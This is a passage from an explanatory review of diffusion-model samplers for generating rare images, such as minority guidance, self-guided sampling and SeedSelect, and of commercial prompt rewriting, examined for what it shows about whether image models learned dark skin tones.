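The weight w sets the strength of the push. Because the classifier learns from the training images, it could supply information that the generator lacks. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) avoids this problem by working without the classifier. At intervals during generation, its sampler estimates the finished image, adds noise to the estimate, and has the same diffusion model restore it. A large difference between the estimate and the restored version suggests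 an unusual image, so the sampler moves in the direction that increases the difference. The method needs no labels or extra training, though it uses a ready-made network to compare images.

Um and Ye compared both methods with an ordinary sampler on the same diffusion models. The first three rows give the FID (lower is better) between the generated images and the rarest real ones, not the whole dataset. The last two give the computing resources used for CelebA on one A100 graphics processor.

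| | Ordinary sampler | Minority guidance | Self-guided sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA portraits | 75.4 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Bedrooms | 63.3 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 18.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Time per image | 0.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.67 s |
| Preparation | None | 2.84 hours | None |

Even a sampler that matched the data perfectly would score badly, because most of its pictures would be common ones, so the ordinary sampler's poor scores are not a sign of lost diversity. The networks stayed the same, so the improvement shows that they could already draw far more people with hats and glasses than they usually do. The self-guided sampler found such images using little beyond the network itself.

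Preparation is the slowest part of minority guidance. It took under three hours for CelebA but more than 40 days on a V100, an older processor, for ImageNet. The self-guided sampler avoids this preparation but takes about 56% longer per image than ordinary sampling. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) starts from noise with a larger variance and skips some timesteps, and it reports results that rival those of the guided methods with much less computation.

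Minority guidance also worked on 13,640 brain scan slices, where the rare images show degenerative disease. It generated images of severe brain shrinkage more often than an ordinary sampler did, and recall against the rarest scans rose from 0.37 to 0.47. On bedroom images, recall fell from 0.16 to 0.10, so the method can generate rare images but still cover only a narrow range of them.

These samplers target images that are unusual for the model, and skin tone need not be what makes them unusual. On CelebA, they may produce people in hats long before they produce people with dark skin. They are also designed to draw rare images more often than such images occur in the data. Both papers warn that someone could reverse the method to suppress rare features.

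Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that such methods find what is rare for one model rather than in the world. Their example is a dog on a white background, which may be unusual in a dataset but is an ordinary sight. They instead steer the sampler with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million varied images, and estimate how common a picture is from the network's response to small changes in it. By this measure, 60% of the 25 rarest pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were birds and 24% were aircraft, including many ostriches and stealth planes.

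For skin tone, relying on DINOv2 shifts the problem to its training data, which consists of images that people chose to collect. Park and Um describe the ostriches and stealth planes as under-represented in web data. Dark skin is common in the world, but a network trained on a skewed collection could still treat it as rare. That mistake would be useful here, because the sampler would draw more dark skin. Apparently no one has published a test of any of these samplers on skin tone.

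### Searching for the right starting noise

In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) looked for how rare a concept must be before a model can't draw it. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of each of 1,000 object types and had a classifier check them. For the quarter of objects that were rarest in the training captions, the classifier judged only about half the pictures correct. These objects typically had fewer than 10,000 training images, though many had thousands.

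They suspected that the model had learned the rare objects but could draw them only from a small part of the possible starting noise. To find that part, their method, SeedSelect, takes a few photographs of the object, typically three to five, and adjusts the noise to reduce

loss = λ · (difference in content) + (1 − λ) · (difference in appearance).

CLIP features supply the first difference, and the diffusion model's own compressed version of the images supplies the second. The network's weights stay fixed.

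People compared SeedSelect's pictures with those from a model fine-tuned on real photographs of the objects. For objects with fewer than 10,000 training images, they chose SeedSelect's picture as the better match 69% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 16%. For objects with more than a million images, they chose the two almost equally often. SeedSelect also kept nearly all of the original model's variety, lowering recall only from 0.20 to 0.18, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.11.

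An ordinary search for noise that produces a rare image takes one to four minutes per image on an A100. A faster version takes one to five minutes for each new concept, then a second or two per image. The noise it finds works for only one prompt. The method also fails for extremely rare concepts with only a few training examples, which suggests that some images are missing from the model.

A search that finds a rare image is harder to interpret than one that fails. With some samplers, almost any image corresponds to some starting noise, so a thorough search could produce a picture that random noise would practically never give. The reference photographs also guide the search. SeedSelect therefore shows that the network can be steered to a rare object, but not how much the network had learned about that object. The same caution applies to the experiment in which reversing the reward optimisation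 of HPS raised the share of Black people.

Samuel and colleagues did not test skin tone. A collection of billions of images should contain far more than 10,000 that show dark skin, so their results give little reason to think that large models never learned it. The same collection could easily contain fewer than 10,000 images of a particular disease on dark skin. The answer may also differ for models damaged by recursive training, since retraining one such model on real photographs only partly restored it.

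### Prompt rewriting in commercial products

A commercial image generator is often more than one model. A language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and filters may discard some of the results. Rewriting the prompt can change the results considerably by itself. Someone who saw only the output of Nizam and Davis's program, which rewrites prompts for Realistic Vision, would think that the image model draws dark-skinned doctors about as often as light-skinned ones.

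The best-known example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Black and Asian people in the uniforms of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google suspended the generation of people. It said it had tuned the product to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. An audit of skin tones just before then might have found plenty of variety, but it would have revealed little about what the underlying image model had learned. Google's explanation did not establish how much of the effect came from rewritten prompts.

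Similar measures could explain Firefly's high share of dark skin in the dermatology audit. A correction added on top of the model could also explain the changes Firefly made to explicit requests in Friedrich and colleagues' tests. More varied training data could also raise the share, but would not explain those changes as easily.

OpenAI announced in 2022 that it had added a diversity correction to DALL-E 2 for prompts that mention a person without specifying race or gender. This may be why DALL-E 2 had the smallest error with ordinary prompts in Nizam and Davis's comparison, though Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose public weights include no such correction, did almost as well. Audits of commercial products therefore reliably show what users see but are poor evidence of what a network has lost.

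### What would settle the question

Researchers could mostly answer this question with a public model such as SDXL. They would generate the same scenes with and without a skin tone in the prompt, at a guidance scale of 1 and at the usual setting, and measure the share of dark skin and the range of skin lightness (L*). The scenes should include unlikely combinations, such as dark skin in snow and pale skin with braids.

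| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Dark skin appears without a request when guidance is low | Guidance suppresses it |
| It appears only on request, with a full range of tones | The model learned it, but its defaults favour other tones |
| It appears on request, but only in typical scenes or with one typical tone | The model learned the category but not its variety |
| It appears in no setting, or only as a poor picture | The model never learned it or has lost it |

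To tell whether a model learned a rare scene from examples or combined it from separately learned concepts, researchers would need to control the training data. They could train several small models on the same photographs, except that the number showing a dark-skinned person in snow would be 0 in one dataset, 100 in another and 10,000 in a third. If the model with no examples drew the scene on request as well as the others, a successful request would be weak evidence that a model had learned from such photographs. If it failed while the model with 100 examples succeeded, a successful request would be good evidence of that learning, even if the model seldom drew the scene unprompted.
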